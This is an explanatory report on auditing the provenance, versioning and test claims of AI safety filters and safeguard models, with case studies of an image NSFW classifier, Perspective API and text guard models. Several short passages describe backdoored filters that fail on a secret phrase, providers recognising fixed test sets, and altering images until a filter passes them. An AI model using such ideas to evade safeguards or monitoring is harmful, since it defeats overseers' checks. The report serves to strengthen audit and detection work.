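# Provenance and documentation standards for safety components in AI pipelines

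## Safety components and the questions an audit asks of them

Companies that build services on large AI models usually add software that checks the main model's inputs and outputs. A classifier may check each prompt and reject requests for help with a weapon. A filter may remove payment card numbers, and a second classifier may check the answer before the user sees it. A safety component is a model or piece of software meant to detect, block, alter or record unsafe inputs or outputs of an AI system (European Union law defines the term differently). Some safety components are a few lines of ordinary code. Others are trained models, called safeguard models, such as a classifier that labels prompts safe or unsafe.

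Many companies download safety components from public repositories or rent them from a cloud provider, so they depend on work they did not do and could not observe. Provenance is the checkable record of where an artifact came from, what went into it, and who made and changed it. An artifact is any file or set of files that people publish and use, such as model weights, a dataset, or a software package. Chuvakin (2025), in *Same same but also different*, a guidance article from Google Cloud, advises teams that face a poorly documented model to start by assembling this record. For many safety components, the record has large gaps. The publisher leaves out the training data, the test results, or any clear account of who the publisher is, so an outside auditor has little to rely on except the maker's word.

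### One request from start to finish

Suppose a customer asks a bank's chatbot, "Why did the shop decline my card, 4111 1111 1111 1111?" The request first reaches a gateway, a program that passes requests from the bank's applications to AI models and returns the answers. In LiteLLM, one such gateway, an operator can attach a check before the call to the model, alongside it, or after it, according to the documentation page *Custom Guardrail*. A filter that runs before the call can mask the card number so that the main model never receives it. A filter that runs alongside the call saves time and can still block a bad request, but its edits may come too late because the request may already have been sent.

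The input classifier runs next. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, the Azure OpenAI service runs both the prompt and the main model's answer through a set of classification models. These sort harmful content into four categories (hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm) and four severity levels. If a prompt is at a blocked level, the application receives an error. The customer's question passes, so the main model writes a reply, and the classifiers check that too. If they flag it, the service withholds some or all of it and marks the response as filtered.

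Many chatbots stream their answers, sending each piece as the model writes it, which complicates the output check. In LiteLLM, a custom check that an operator attaches after the call normally runs on a streamed answer only once the customer has received all of it, so it can log the answer but not block it. Some of LiteLLM's built-in checks hold the text back by default until it passes, though an operator can switch this off. The same classifier, with the same weights, can therefore block answers in one configuration and only log them in another.

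Finally, the gateway logs the result of each check for compliance staff and auditors to read later. In this service, the card filter, the two classifiers and the log are all safety components, and so is the gateway, because it runs the checks. The main model is not one, even if its developer trained it to refuse some requests, because its job is to answer. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025), a paper from an industry project under the standards body OASIS, treats every such filter as a separate link in the supply chain, with its own dependencies, update schedule and ways of being compromised. The bank may be relying on four or five makers to answer one question about a card.

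### Faults that nobody notices

Customers complain within minutes when the main model breaks, but not when a filter does, because the chatbot keeps answering, if anything more readily than before. Microsoft acknowledges that if its filtering system is down or too slow, the request completes without filtering and the application receives the usual success code. The only sign of the failure is an error message in one field of the response, which a developer has to know to look for.

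Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, runs classifiers that are supposed to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), those classifiers did not run on any traffic through the company's human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. Outside contractors use these platforms to converse with the models and rate their answers. Roughly 50,000 people had access and produced about 133 million exchanges. A flag that Anthropic meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so reviewers did not notice the fault for eleven months. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, written during that period, had not considered these platforms as a source of risk.

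After finding the gap, Anthropic had one of its models reread everything the contractors and staff had typed. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk, all but 62 of which came from Anthropic's own teams or from people assigned to attack the safeguards. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Still, the company concluded that other similar faults had become more likely. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, was struck more by how long such mistakes last, and at what scale, than by the mistake itself.

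In this case, a setting kept the classifiers from running. Nobody has suggested that they came from the wrong source or had been altered, so better provenance would not have prevented the failure. The case is evidence about detection. It shows that a safeguard can be entirely absent for most of a year, even at a company that designs such safeguards itself, while the service around it looks healthy.

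Deliberate sabotage would be harder to detect than an outage. The Coalition for Secure AI warns that an attacker who controlled a filter could let chosen users or queries through while security monitoring showed nothing unusual. The coalition presents this as a threat to plan for and cites no incident. Even a filter that is off for everyone can escape notice, and one that fails only on a secret phrase will pass almost any routine test. An auditor who can only observe the filter in operation will probably miss the phrase, and so needs evidence of where the filter came from and how its maker produced it.

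### Five questions, and a ten-line package

Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024), in *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain*, a white paper from Google, list ten things an organization should be able to answer about any model it uses, from who created it to whether its datasets carry licensing restrictions. For an auditor of a safety component, most of that list comes down to five questions:

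1. Who published this?
2. What is it made of?
3. Is this file the one they published?
4. Was it made in the way they say?
5. Does it perform as they say?

Software security has developed practices that help answer several of these questions, and they are easiest to follow in a small example. Suppose a developer publishes a ten-line package that masks card numbers. It uses one outside library to search a text for sixteen digits in a row, then replaces them with asterisks.

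A software bill of materials (SBOM) addresses the question "What is it made of?" It is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software. The US National Security Agency (NSA, 2026) describes it as a nested inventory, a "list of ingredients". The list for the card masker, for example, names the search library and then whatever the search library uses. This depth helps when somebody discovers a flaw. Chaudhuri and colleagues recall that Log4j, a Java library with a serious vulnerability known as Log4Shell, sat as many as twelve layers down in some programs, and patching it meant working up through all of them. Agencies in several countries now share a baseline for these lists, CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which updates a US document of 2021. The Australian partner, ASD's ACSC (2026), notes that the baseline applies to all software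 and that AI systems may need more. An SBOM by itself is only the maker's statement, and a developer who wants to hide a component can leave it off.

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. Changing one character in the ten lines changes the hash. If the developer posts the hash on her website, a user can compute the hash of the downloaded copy and compare the two. But an intruder who can swap the file can often swap the posted hash too. A digital signature addresses this problem by proving cryptographically that the holder of a given key or identity approved exactly these bytes. With a signature, a user can answer "Is this file the one they published?" The user can also partly answer "Who published this?", but only by knowing whose signature to expect, since a stranger can sign a malicious file. Many publishers never sign their files. Hugging Face, the public repository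 where many developers share models, offered signing with keys that uploaders manage themselves, but Chaudhuri and colleagues found that few uploaders used it, probably because managing keys is tedious and easy to get wrong.

Users seldom install source code directly. They download a package built from it, and an attacker can tamper with the build. In the SolarWinds attack of 2020, intruders planted malicious code in the update process of a network product and so got into thousands of companies and the US government. Similarly, the card masker's ten public lines could be harmless while the package on the download page contains an eleventh that sends every card number to a stranger. The developer's signature would still be valid if she signed the package without knowing about the extra line.

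An attestation is a signed statement about an artifact. In a build attestation, the build system records which source and dependencies it used, which steps it ran, and the hash of the output file. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a graded standard for such records. A build attestation is evidence on the question "Was it made in the way they say?", but only if the build system is sound. Because anyone can write a plausible history afterward, Chaudhuri and colleagues count the record as useful protection only when a trusted, isolated builder produces it during the build.

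With a reproducible build, the auditor does not have to trust the builder. Under the standard definition, from Reproducible Builds' *Definitions*, a build is reproducible if anyone with the same source code, build environment and instructions can produce a bit-for-bit identical copy. The auditor builds the card masker on her own machine and compares hashes, which differ because of the eleventh line. The Open Source Security Foundation's glossary entry *Reproducible Build* adds that several outsiders can do this independently, agree on the correct result and treat any deviation as suspect.

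The card masker could have a complete SBOM, a valid signature, a build attestation and a matching rebuild, and still miss a card number. The bank's customer typed hers with spaces, and the package lets it through because it looks for sixteen digits in a row. The file has integrity, meaning that nobody has altered it, but it lacks quality, meaning that it does not do its job. Supply-chain security is mostly about integrity, and a footnote in Chaudhuri and colleagues' paper puts the quality of a model's behavior outside the paper's scope. The card masker's flaw is easy to fix because the package is only ten lines of code, and anyone who reads them can see the missing case.

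### When the component is a model

A model consists of code and weights, which are numbers, often billions of them, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. An engineer can take compiled software apart and work out its logic. But Chaudhuri and colleagues argue that no one can predict what a model will do by studying its weights, so the only option is to try inputs and observe the outputs, and any trial covers a tiny fraction of the inputs that could occur.

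A safeguard model's behavior comes from the data used to train it. The model usually starts as a base model, which someone, often another company, has already trained on a large general collection of text. Training means adjusting the weights until the model's outputs come close to the right answers in a set of examples. The maker of the safeguard then fine-tunes the base model by training it further on a smaller set of examples for one narrow task. For a classifier, a person or a program has labeled each example safe or unsafe. Two teams could start with the same base model and the same prompts, disagree about whether a question on lock-picking is unsafe, and end up with different classifiers. A malicious labeler or a bug in a labeling program can also change the result. The base model may have problems of its own, such as a backdoor, which is a hidden behavior that only a particular input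 triggers.

Some newer safeguards take part of their policy from outside the weights. Older classifiers learned a policy from collected examples of violations, so a company that changed its rules had to collect new examples and retrain (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI's open safety classifiers take a written policy as input and apply it to content. An auditor therefore has to check the policy text as well as the weights, because changing the text changes the filter even when the weights stay the same.

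Classifiers make two kinds of error. A false positive is a harmless input that the classifier flags, and a false negative is a harmful one that it misses. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 prompts are harmful, and that a classifier catches 90 of them but also flags 198 of the 9,900 harmless ones. It has 10 false negatives and 198 false positives, so more than two thirds of the prompts it flags are harmless. Its accuracy, the share of prompts it gets right, is about 98 percent, while a filter that never flags anything would reach 99 percent. An auditor therefore learns very little about a classifier's errors when its model card (the document that describes a model's purpose, training, tests and limits) gives only an accuracy figure.

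Developers can change these error rates by changing the training data. When Anthropic revised the biology safeguards of its Claude Fable 5 model, it rewrote the rules on prohibited and allowed content and retrained the classifier on new data produced from them. It then checked that the new classifier would still generally trigger on harmful material. The new classifier flags far fewer harmless biology questions. A bill of materials that listed only the base model, the code and the training framework could be identical for both versions.

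A list of datasets does not show the proportions in which the developer mixed them. The Coalition for Secure AI gives the example of 80 percent from high-confidence sources, 15 percent from trusted news and 5 percent from forums. Mixing the same datasets in other proportions would produce a different model. The coalition therefore wants a manifest that records the exact version, origin and hash of each data source, statistics on how much of it the developer used, the mixing proportions, and every transformation of the raw data. An auditor could use this manifest to trace a known fault back to its source, but not to predict which prompts the classifier will miss.

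The practices apply unevenly to models. Hashes and signatures work on weights as they do on any file, but the party that uploads a model may not be the one that trained it, and the uploader's signature authenticates only the upload. A bill of materials must also list datasets and base models, and this extended version is called an AIBOM. Training can be treated as the build step, but Chaudhuri and colleagues observe that it often involves improvised steps that no central configuration records, and that developers can add new data during a run. A complete attestation is therefore hard to produce, and repeating the training exactly is even harder.

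A signed test result is the closest counterpart to the question "Does it perform as they say?" Chaudhuri and colleagues mention that organizations may choose to test models in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that can prove to outsiders which code it ran, and record the results in a signed attestation. The attestation can tie a score to an exact file and an exact test. The auditor still has to read the test to see whether its prompts resemble what customers type, including card numbers with spaces.

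## An image filter with undisclosed training data and a toxicity scorer that users could not pin

Websites that accept pictures often use a classifier to catch sexually explicit ones before other users see them. One of the most downloaded, Falconsai/nsfw_image_detection, comes from Falcons AI, a company in Ras Al Khaimah, according to Middle East AI News' *UAE AI model tops 50 million monthly downloads* (2025). It labels each image "normal" or "nsfw" (not safe for work) and is free for anyone to use.

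Falconsai's *nsfw_image_detection* had 50.8 million downloads in the 28 days to February 14, 2025, the sixth-highest figure on Hugging Face. Later that year, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) surveyed 1.86 million models on the site in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* and found it the most downloaded. It ranked second in January 2026, according to Cloudsmith's *Top 10 most popular LLM models on Hugging Face* (2026). The model's own page shows a much lower but undated count of about 6.2 million downloads in a month. Downloads are a rough measure of use, since a server that fetches the model at every restart is counted each time.

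Other companies also distribute the model. Microsoft's Azure catalog lists it as *falconsai-nsfw-image-detection*, version 1. The listing includes instructions for sending an image and reading the score, but no information about training data or tests. Replicate hosts a copy, *nsfw_image_detection*, which has handled more than 61 million requests.

### The model card

Falconsai's model card gives a fair amount of technical detail. The developers started with a Vision Transformer, a type of neural network for images, pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a large image collection. They fine-tuned it on a proprietary dataset of about 80,000 images, with a batch size of 16 and a learning rate (which controls the size of each adjustment to the weights) of 0.00005. The card lists an accuracy of 98.04 percent.

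The card omits almost everything an auditor would ask about the 80,000 images, including their sources, the number in each class, and whether the people in them agreed to this use. It also omits the labeling rules, so readers cannot tell whether a man in swimming trunks or a Renaissance nude counts as "normal". Two developers could label such images differently and both report 98 percent. The card also includes code for running a second model, which has a different design called YOLOv9, but does not explain how that model was trained.

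The card does not describe the test set either, but its size can be calculated from other figures. The test ran for 304.98 seconds at 52.462 images per second, which comes to 16,000 images, so an accuracy of 0.980375 means 15,686 right answers and 314 wrong ones. Since 16,000 is a fifth of 80,000, the developers probably set aside part of their own collection for testing, which is common practice. If so, the test measured how well the model agreed with the same labeling rules on more pictures from the same sources. The pictures that a website's users upload may be quite different.

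### How many flags are right

A moderator who reviews flagged images wants to know how many of the flags are right. The answer depends on how common explicit images are on the site and on two rates that the card does not give: sensitivity, the share of explicit images that the model catches, and specificity, the share of harmless ones that it lets through. Assume that both are 98 percent and that 1 percent of uploads are explicit. All three numbers are assumptions, chosen for illustration. The share of flags that are right is then:

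(0.98 × 0.01) / (0.98 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 0.99) ≈ 0.33

About one in three flags is correct, much as with the prompt classifier in the earlier example, because harmless uploads are far more common than explicit ones. That share would rise to about 84 percent if 10 percent of uploads were explicit, and fall below 5 percent if only 0.1 percent were.

The 314 errors may also fall unevenly between the classes. Suppose half of the 16,000 test images were explicit, and the model is used on a site where 1 percent of uploads are explicit. If every error was a missed explicit image, all the model's flags on that site would be right. If every error was a false alarm, the model wrongly flagged 3.9 percent of harmless images, and only about one flag in five on the site would be right. The accuracy on the card would be the same in both cases. Publishing the numbers of explicit images caught and missed, and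 of harmless images passed and flagged, would distinguish these cases without revealing anyone's picture.

*DiffusionDB* (2022), a dataset of images that people generated with the model Stable Diffusion, includes a test of another explicit-image detector on 5,000 random images that the researchers labeled by hand. The detector caught 97 percent of the explicit images, but only 31.5 percent of its flags were correct.

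Falconsai's own model did much worse than its card suggests when a competitor tested it. In *KidsNanny*, Panchal, Talsaniya and colleagues (2026) ran it on 1,054 images from the "Sexual" category of UnsafeBench, a benchmark for image safety classifiers that labels 683 of them unsafe. Accuracy was 59 percent. The model caught only 41 percent of the unsafe images, although 91 percent of its flags were right. That last figure is high partly because nearly two thirds of the test images were unsafe. The published percentages imply 27 false alarms among the 371 safe images, or about 7 percent. With the same error rates on a site where 1 percent of uploads are explicit, only about one flag in twenty would be right.

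Panchal and colleagues built one of the filters in the comparison, and they acknowledge the conflict of interest. But Falconsai's model is free to download, so anyone who obtains the benchmark can repeat the test. The low catch rate is harder to interpret because, without Falconsai's labeling rules, an outsider cannot tell whether the model misses images that its makers would have called explicit or the benchmark uses a broader definition of unsafe.

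The choice of test images matters at least as much as the choice of model. On 11,685 pictures without people, every model that Panchal and colleagues tested, including Falconsai's, correctly passed about 99 percent. Art is much harder to classify. In *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (2024), three explicit-image classifiers wrongly flagged 21.5 to 47.9 percent of a set of censored contemporary artworks and 7.4 to 35.8 percent of images from WikiArt, an online art collection. *UnsafeBench* (2024) reports that classifiers trained only on real-world images do worse on AI-generated ones. Falconsai's users cannot find out whether its 80,000 training images included art or AI-generated pictures.

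### A scorer that changed without notice

Users of Falconsai's *nsfw_image_detection* do at least have the model file. The repository holds 343 megabytes of weights and an identifier for each change, so users can pin a version (set their software to always load that one). They can also hash the file, keep a copy and repeat a test years later.

Users of Perspective API, a service run by the Google unit Jigsaw, have never been able to do any of this. They send a text to the service and receive a score between 0 and 1 for "toxicity", Jigsaw's term for rude or unreasonable remarks that tend to drive others out of a conversation. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) traces the service's history from its launch in 2017. It was free, processed 500 million requests a day at its peak, and screened reader comments for publishers such as the New York Times. Researchers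 also used it. Of 241 papers that used or studied it, 29 used it to remove toxic text from the training data of language models, and 61 used it to evaluate the models.

Jigsaw retrained the scorer from time to time. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) tested how much this mattered by scoring old texts again. Since the texts were identical, any difference had to come from the scorer. The paper started with RealToxicityPrompts, about 100,000 sentences that other researchers had scored before September 2020. Those researchers had chosen 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the toxicity scale and cut each one in two, so that a language model could complete the first half, the prompt.

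In February 2023, 11,676 prompts scored above 0.5, down from 21,744. About 10,000 prompts had changed from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 from non-toxic to toxic. Only 5,228 full sentences remained in the top quarter of the scale.

Many of these changes look like improvements. The score for a fragment that began "Arthropods are invertebrate animals" fell from 0.84 to 0.11, and the score for "Are you developing an IoT product" fell from 0.78 to 0.02. The new version also caught some obscenities that the old one had missed. A publisher that screened comments probably gained from the update if it rechecked the score at which it blocked them. If it kept a threshold set in 2020, it was now letting through comments that it would previously have blocked, perhaps including some that it would have been right to block.

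Researchers who compared new scores with old ones had a different problem. HELM, a public benchmark, had scored the answers of 37 language models at different times. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the stored answers in April 2023, when the benchmark was about six months old. The share of answers counted as toxic changed for 13 models, which caused 24 changes in the ranking. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th least toxic to 23rd, although its answers had not changed. The researchers also rescored the results of a technique for making models less toxic, published only months earlier. Its average worst-case toxicity dropped from 33.2 to 23.6 percent, and the researchers found no announcement that would explain the drop.

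Jigsaw had an online group for announcements but told its members that it could not notify them of every update. It offered no way to call an earlier version. The documentation also omitted some of the service's limits. Hartmann and colleagues cite a finding that the service scored only the first 501 characters of each text, so a customer who relied on it for long posts unknowingly left the rest unchecked.

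Jigsaw was nonetheless more open than most commercial providers. It published model cards, advice on thresholds, training corpora and tests of its scorer for bias. Hartmann and colleagues point out that critics found so many faults partly because of this openness. But Jigsaw did not document who had labeled the training data. Although outsiders could show that the scorer flagged African-American English too often, or rated German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages, they could not establish whether the cause was the labelers, their instructions or the choice of texts.

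Perspective will run until December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, and Jigsaw stopped accepting requests for access or higher quotas after February. The company cites lower demand for a standalone tool and offers no direct help with migration. From January 2027, nobody will be able to reproduce a Perspective score. Hartmann and colleagues have archived scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, so researchers will be able to compare a new scorer with Perspective on those texts, but not on others. They have also asked Jigsaw to release the model versions and the labeling guidelines. If it does, Perspective will become easier to trace than Falconsai's model, whose users have the exact model file but do not know what data it was trained on.

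### Version control for a hosted safeguard

A provider can keep a model's weights private and still date each version, give it a permanent identifier, let customers choose which version answers their requests, and announce changes in advance. Hosted models can be versioned; Replicate, for example, lists an identifier for its hosted copy of the Falconsai model. Hartmann and colleagues criticize OpenAI's moderation service because customers call it by the name "omni-moderation-latest", and the model under that name may change. They cite EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness, a widely used open-source program for testing language models, as a better example. Its contributors raise a test's version number whenever a change would make new results incomparable with earlier ones, and they record the date and the reason.

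A toxicity filter that never changes gets worse as people invent new slurs and coded phrases, so old versions cannot stay in service forever. A provider could offer both the old and new versions for a few months so that customers can score the same texts with each and adjust their thresholds before they switch.

Even then, the customer must trust the provider that an identifier always refers to the same model, because she cannot hash weights she does not have. But she can test the model's behavior. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that benchmark maintainers keep a fixed control set of texts and rescore it whenever they add a model. A customer using a hosted filter could do the same every week, storing the texts, scores and date and comparing each new set of scores with the last. Most classifiers give the same text the same score every time, apart from tiny rounding differences, so a larger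 shift means that something has changed. She needs human labels only to decide whether the change was an improvement.

The set of texts can be fairly small. If an update noticeably changes the scores of a share f of all texts, the probability that n randomly chosen texts include at least one of them is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. For an update that affects one text in a hundred, 300 texts give a 95 percent chance of detecting it. Changes to Perspective between 2020 and 2023 moved about a tenth of the RealToxicityPrompts prompts across a score of 0.5, so 30 prompts from that dataset would probably have been enough.

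If the company sends its control texts through the same route as its customers' requests, it will also notice when the filter is off, as Anthropic's was for eleven months on its contractor platforms. The method is weak against deliberate deception, because a random set will almost certainly miss a secret phrase, and a provider that sees the same 300 texts every Monday could learn to recognize them. The company should keep the set private and regularly replace part of it, leaving enough old texts for comparison.

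### Reasons to withhold training data

Falconsai does not explain why it keeps its images private, but there is a strong privacy argument for doing so. Explicit pictures show real people, many of whom never agreed to appear in a dataset, and some pictures are illegal to share. NudeNet, a dataset for training nudity detectors, contains more than 700,000 images from social media, image hosts and pornography sites. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, a charity, reported in *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* that nearly 680 of these were known or suspected to be sexual abuse images or other harmful images of minors. More than 120 showed identified or known victims. The dataset had been available for download since June 2019, so publishing it had spread these images for years.

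On the other hand, the charity could find the images because it could get the dataset. There is no evidence that Falconsai's collection contains anything similar, but no outsider can check. A company could allow a check without publishing its dataset. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* describes how researchers searched a dataset of billions of images, mainly with tools such as PhotoDNA, which compare an image's fingerprint with databases of known abuse material. The researchers did not view the abuse images. A company could commission the same search of a private dataset and publish the result, although the search would find only images already in the databases.

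The other argument for secrecy is that disclosure enables misuse, because someone who knows what a filter was trained on can guess what the training data lacked. If it contained no drawings, for example, an abuser would try drawings. This argument has some force for a hosted service, which can limit the number of attempts and watch for suspicious ones. It is much weaker for Falconsai, because an abuser can already download the model and alter an image on his own computer until it passes. It hardly applies to version dates and change notices, from which an attacker learns little beyond when to try again.

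Developers can disclose a lot about their training data without releasing any images. NsfwSpy, another image classifier, comes with definitions and image counts for its four classes. An auditor can see that about half of its 537,000 training images are "neutral", and that topless men are classed as "sexy", separate from nudity. In November 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a model card for a classifier of child sexual abuse images, whose training images it could never release. The card has sections on definitions, data handling, dataset composition, duplicate removal, performance across demographic groups, and precision in live use. Panchal and colleagues keep their data sources and statistics secret for commercial reasons, but they do state that they did not train on images from their test sets or on child sexual abuse material.

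Such statements still rest on the developer's word. A developer can make them easier to check later by publishing one hash of the complete dataset, which reveals nothing about the images. An auditor who later examines the data under a confidentiality agreement can compute the hash and confirm that nobody has replaced or cleaned up the dataset since the hash was published. A match would not prove that the model was trained on those images, because the hash does not connect the dataset to the weights.

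## What the makers of text safeguard models disclose

Several large AI companies publish safeguard models for text, most with far more documentation than Falconsai's image filter. Five families are widely used: OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, Meta's Llama Guard, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, Google's ShieldGemma and IBM's Granite Guardian. Each is a language model that its maker trained further to label prompts and answers. Anyone who accepts the license can download the weights.

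Finding the current version of a safeguard model takes some care. Google DeepMind's *ShieldGemma 2* describes a model for images, and Google's *ShieldGemma* documentation still listed the first ShieldGemma as the model for text in January 2026. IBM released its latest safeguard in April 2026, according to IBM Research's *Granite Guardian 4.1 8B* (2026), but the code examples in IBM's documentation load version 3.3. The paper that describes the human labeling, *Granite Guardian* (2024), predates both versions.

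The table compares these documents with Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B*, the Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), and two OpenAI documents, the announcement *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) and the technical report *Performance and baseline evaluations* (2025), which covers both sizes of the model. "Not stated" means the maker's documents omit the item, and "not checked" means they may or may not include it.

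| | gpt-oss-safeguard | Llama Guard 4 | Qwen3Guard | ShieldGemma 1 | Granite Guardian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maker | OpenAI | Meta | Qwen Team | Google DeepMind | IBM |
| Base model | gpt-oss (20b, 120b) | Llama 4 Scout, cut down to 12 billion parameters | Qwen3, instruction-tuned | Gemma 2 | Granite |
| Training data | Includes examples of conflicting instructions; classification data and size not stated | Data from two Llama Guard 3 models, plus multilingual and multi-image data; size not stated | Over 1.19 million samples, human-annotated and synthetic | Not checked | Public HH-RLHF prompts with model answers, plus synthetic data; 7,000 human-labeled pairs; total not checked |
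| Source of labels | Not stated for the open models | Not stated on this card | Votes by Qwen models, with human labels as a reference | Not checked | Annotators at DataForce; early Granite Guardian versions |
| Training data released | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated; one test set is public | Not checked | Not checked |
| Safety policy | Written by the customer | 14 published categories | Nine published categories, three severity levels | Predefined; text not checked | Published criteria; customers can add their own |
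| Maker's tests | Internal test with several policies; two public datasets | In-house test | Public benchmarks and a private Chinese test | Not checked | Public leaderboard; other tests not checked |
| License | Apache 2.0 | Llama 4 Community License | Apache 2.0 | Not checked | Apache 2.0 |

OpenAI discloses little about the training data for its downloadable safeguard models. It states that it fine-tuned them from gpt-oss without adding biological or cybersecurity data. It also used examples of conflicting instructions to teach them whose instructions take priority, but it does not describe the data that taught them to classify content. For Safety Reasoner, an internal tool that works in the same way, OpenAI says it rewarded the model when its labels matched the judgments of human experts.

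The Qwen Team discloses much more, but one step of its account is contradictory. The team found that doubling the share of safe examples in the training data made a classifier more permissive. To find borderline cases, it used this effect to train a strict model and a loose one, then marked samples as "controversial" where the two disagreed. But according to the report, the strict model received extra safe examples and the loose one extra unsafe examples, which is the reverse of what the finding implies. One of the two statements is probably a mistake, and anyone rebuilding the dataset would have to find out which by experiment.

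In a March 2025 copy of Google's *ShieldGemma 2 model card*, the text listed the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 3 as the base model, while the machine-readable header listed the pretrained version. A program that compiled a bill of materials from the header would have recorded a different base model from the one given in the text.

### A policy that arrives with each request

gpt-oss-safeguard is one of the safeguards that read a written policy at run time instead of learning it from labeled examples. It receives the policy together with the content to check, and returns a label with its reasoning. A bank could give it a policy against requests for other customers' balances on Monday and add a paragraph about loan scams on Tuesday.

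The wording of the policy matters a good deal. OpenAI wrote its *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) with ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools), an organization that promotes open-source safety software. The guide recommends that a policy include instructions, definitions, criteria and a few borderline examples. Policies of 400 to 600 tokens (words or parts of words) worked best in early tests, although the model can work with about 10,000. Checking several policies at once reduces accuracy somewhat. The guide's sample spam policy includes an instruction to lower the severity by one level when a case is unclear, and deleting it would probably make the filter stricter on such cases.

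The result also depends on the reasoning effort, which the operator sets to low, medium or high, and on the input format. OpenAI warns that the model will not work correctly unless the input is in a format called harmony. An auditor therefore needs the policy, the settings and the weights. A company could hash each version of its policy and log that hash with every decision, so that the auditor could later see which rules applied to a given message. Customers who supply their own criteria to Granite Guardian could do the same with those criteria, which IBM says they need to test.

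OpenAI measured how well the model follows policies in an internal test with several policies at once. An input counted as correct only if the model's labels matched the expected ones for every policy. gpt-oss-safeguard-120b got 46.3 percent of the inputs right, compared with 43.2 percent for GPT-5 in its reasoning mode and 32.5 percent for the gpt-oss model that OpenAI made it from. Safety Reasoner got 52.2 percent right.

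Readers cannot easily tell whether 46.3 percent is good, because OpenAI does not give the number of policies. If the model's errors on different policies were independent, the score would correspond to about 68 percent accuracy per policy with two policies, 86 percent with five, and 93 percent with ten. OpenAI also does not give the number of inputs, so readers cannot judge whether the model's 3.1-point lead over GPT-5 could be chance. Ruling out chance at the usual 95 percent level would take roughly 2,000 inputs per model if each model were tested on a separate random sample, and possibly fewer if both were tested on the same inputs.

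Outsiders have the weights but cannot rerun this test, because OpenAI has not published the inputs, policies or expected labels. OpenAI also tested the model on two public datasets: a moderation set it released in 2022, and ToxicChat, which consists of questions people asked an open-source chatbot. It used internal policies for the first and a short prompt adapted from internal policies for the second, but published neither. An outsider who runs the model on these datasets with a different policy and gets a lower score therefore cannot tell whether the policy caused the difference.

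Readers may also be confused about which model OpenAI itself uses. ROOST's announcement, *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency*, describes the release as access to "a moderation model currently used" in important products. But OpenAI's results list Safety Reasoner separately from the released models, with almost six points between it and the larger released one. Someone who audits the released model is therefore examining a model closely related to OpenAI's own filter rather than the filter itself.

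### How an average can hide the choice of settings

Most tests of text safeguards report an F1 score, which combines two rates. Recall is the share of unsafe items that the model catches (the previous section called this sensitivity), and precision is the share of its flags that are right. With precision P and recall R,

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A filter's F1 score depends on the share of test items that are unsafe. If that share is p, a filter that flags everything has a recall of 1 and a precision of p, so its F1 is 2p / (1 + p). When half the items are unsafe, this filter scores 67 percent and a coin toss scores about 50 percent. A filter can therefore score in the sixties without distinguishing safe items from unsafe ones.

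Qwen3Guard's main results show how a single average can mislead. Its text-generating version labels content safe, controversial or unsafe, and users can choose to count controversial content as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). On ToxicChat, the largest model's F1 was 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode. On Aegis, which has stricter labels, it was 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode.

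The Qwen Team reported that Qwen3Guard averaged 90.0 over seven English prompt datasets, the highest in its comparison. According to a note under the results, this average uses the better of the model's two modes, strict and loose, on each dataset. A company that deploys the model has to pick a mode before it knows what users will type. Over the same datasets, strict mode averages 86.2 and loose mode 86.3, both slightly below the 87.0 of a rival, PolyGuard-Qwen-7B. On English answers rather than prompts, Qwen3Guard stays ahead in either mode.

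The choice of datasets also affects the comparison. On Chinese prompts, the same model averaged 85.1 and PolyGuard-Qwen-7B averaged 68.4. One of the three datasets in that average was a private collection on politically sensitive topics, which are a category in the Qwen Team's own policy. Without that dataset, the lead shrinks from 16.7 points to about 5.

Meta left competing models out of its tests of Llama Guard 4 because they typically follow other policies, which in its view made direct comparisons impossible. It does publish enough figures to show users the model's weaknesses. In the in-house test, Llama Guard 4 caught 69 percent of unsafe English answers and wrongly flagged 11 percent of safe ones. In seven other languages, it caught only 43 percent of unsafe answers on average. Outsiders cannot check these figures because the test set is private.

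### Independent comparisons

Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *POLY-GUARD*, tested 19 safeguards against written rules from laws, company policies and professional guidance. They used a program to collect more than 150 policy documents and GPT-4o to extract over 1,000 rules from them. They then had models with little or no safety training write examples that broke a particular rule, and generated harmless counterparts on the same topics. They tested the safeguards on the resulting set of more than 100,000 examples in eight fields.

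On the part drawn from the EU AI Act, the three-billion-parameter Granite Guardian had an F1 of 67.9, the best of the 19, while Llama Guard 4 had 5.3 and the smallest ShieldGemma had 0. But if half of the examples were unsafe, as the pairing suggests, a filter that flagged everything would have scored 66.7. Granite Guardian caught 79 percent of the violations, so it must also have flagged many of the harmless examples. The smallest Llama Guard 3 beat Llama Guard 4 by 45 points on the AI Act part, although it scored between 46 and 52 on all twelve parts of the benchmark, about the same as random guessing.

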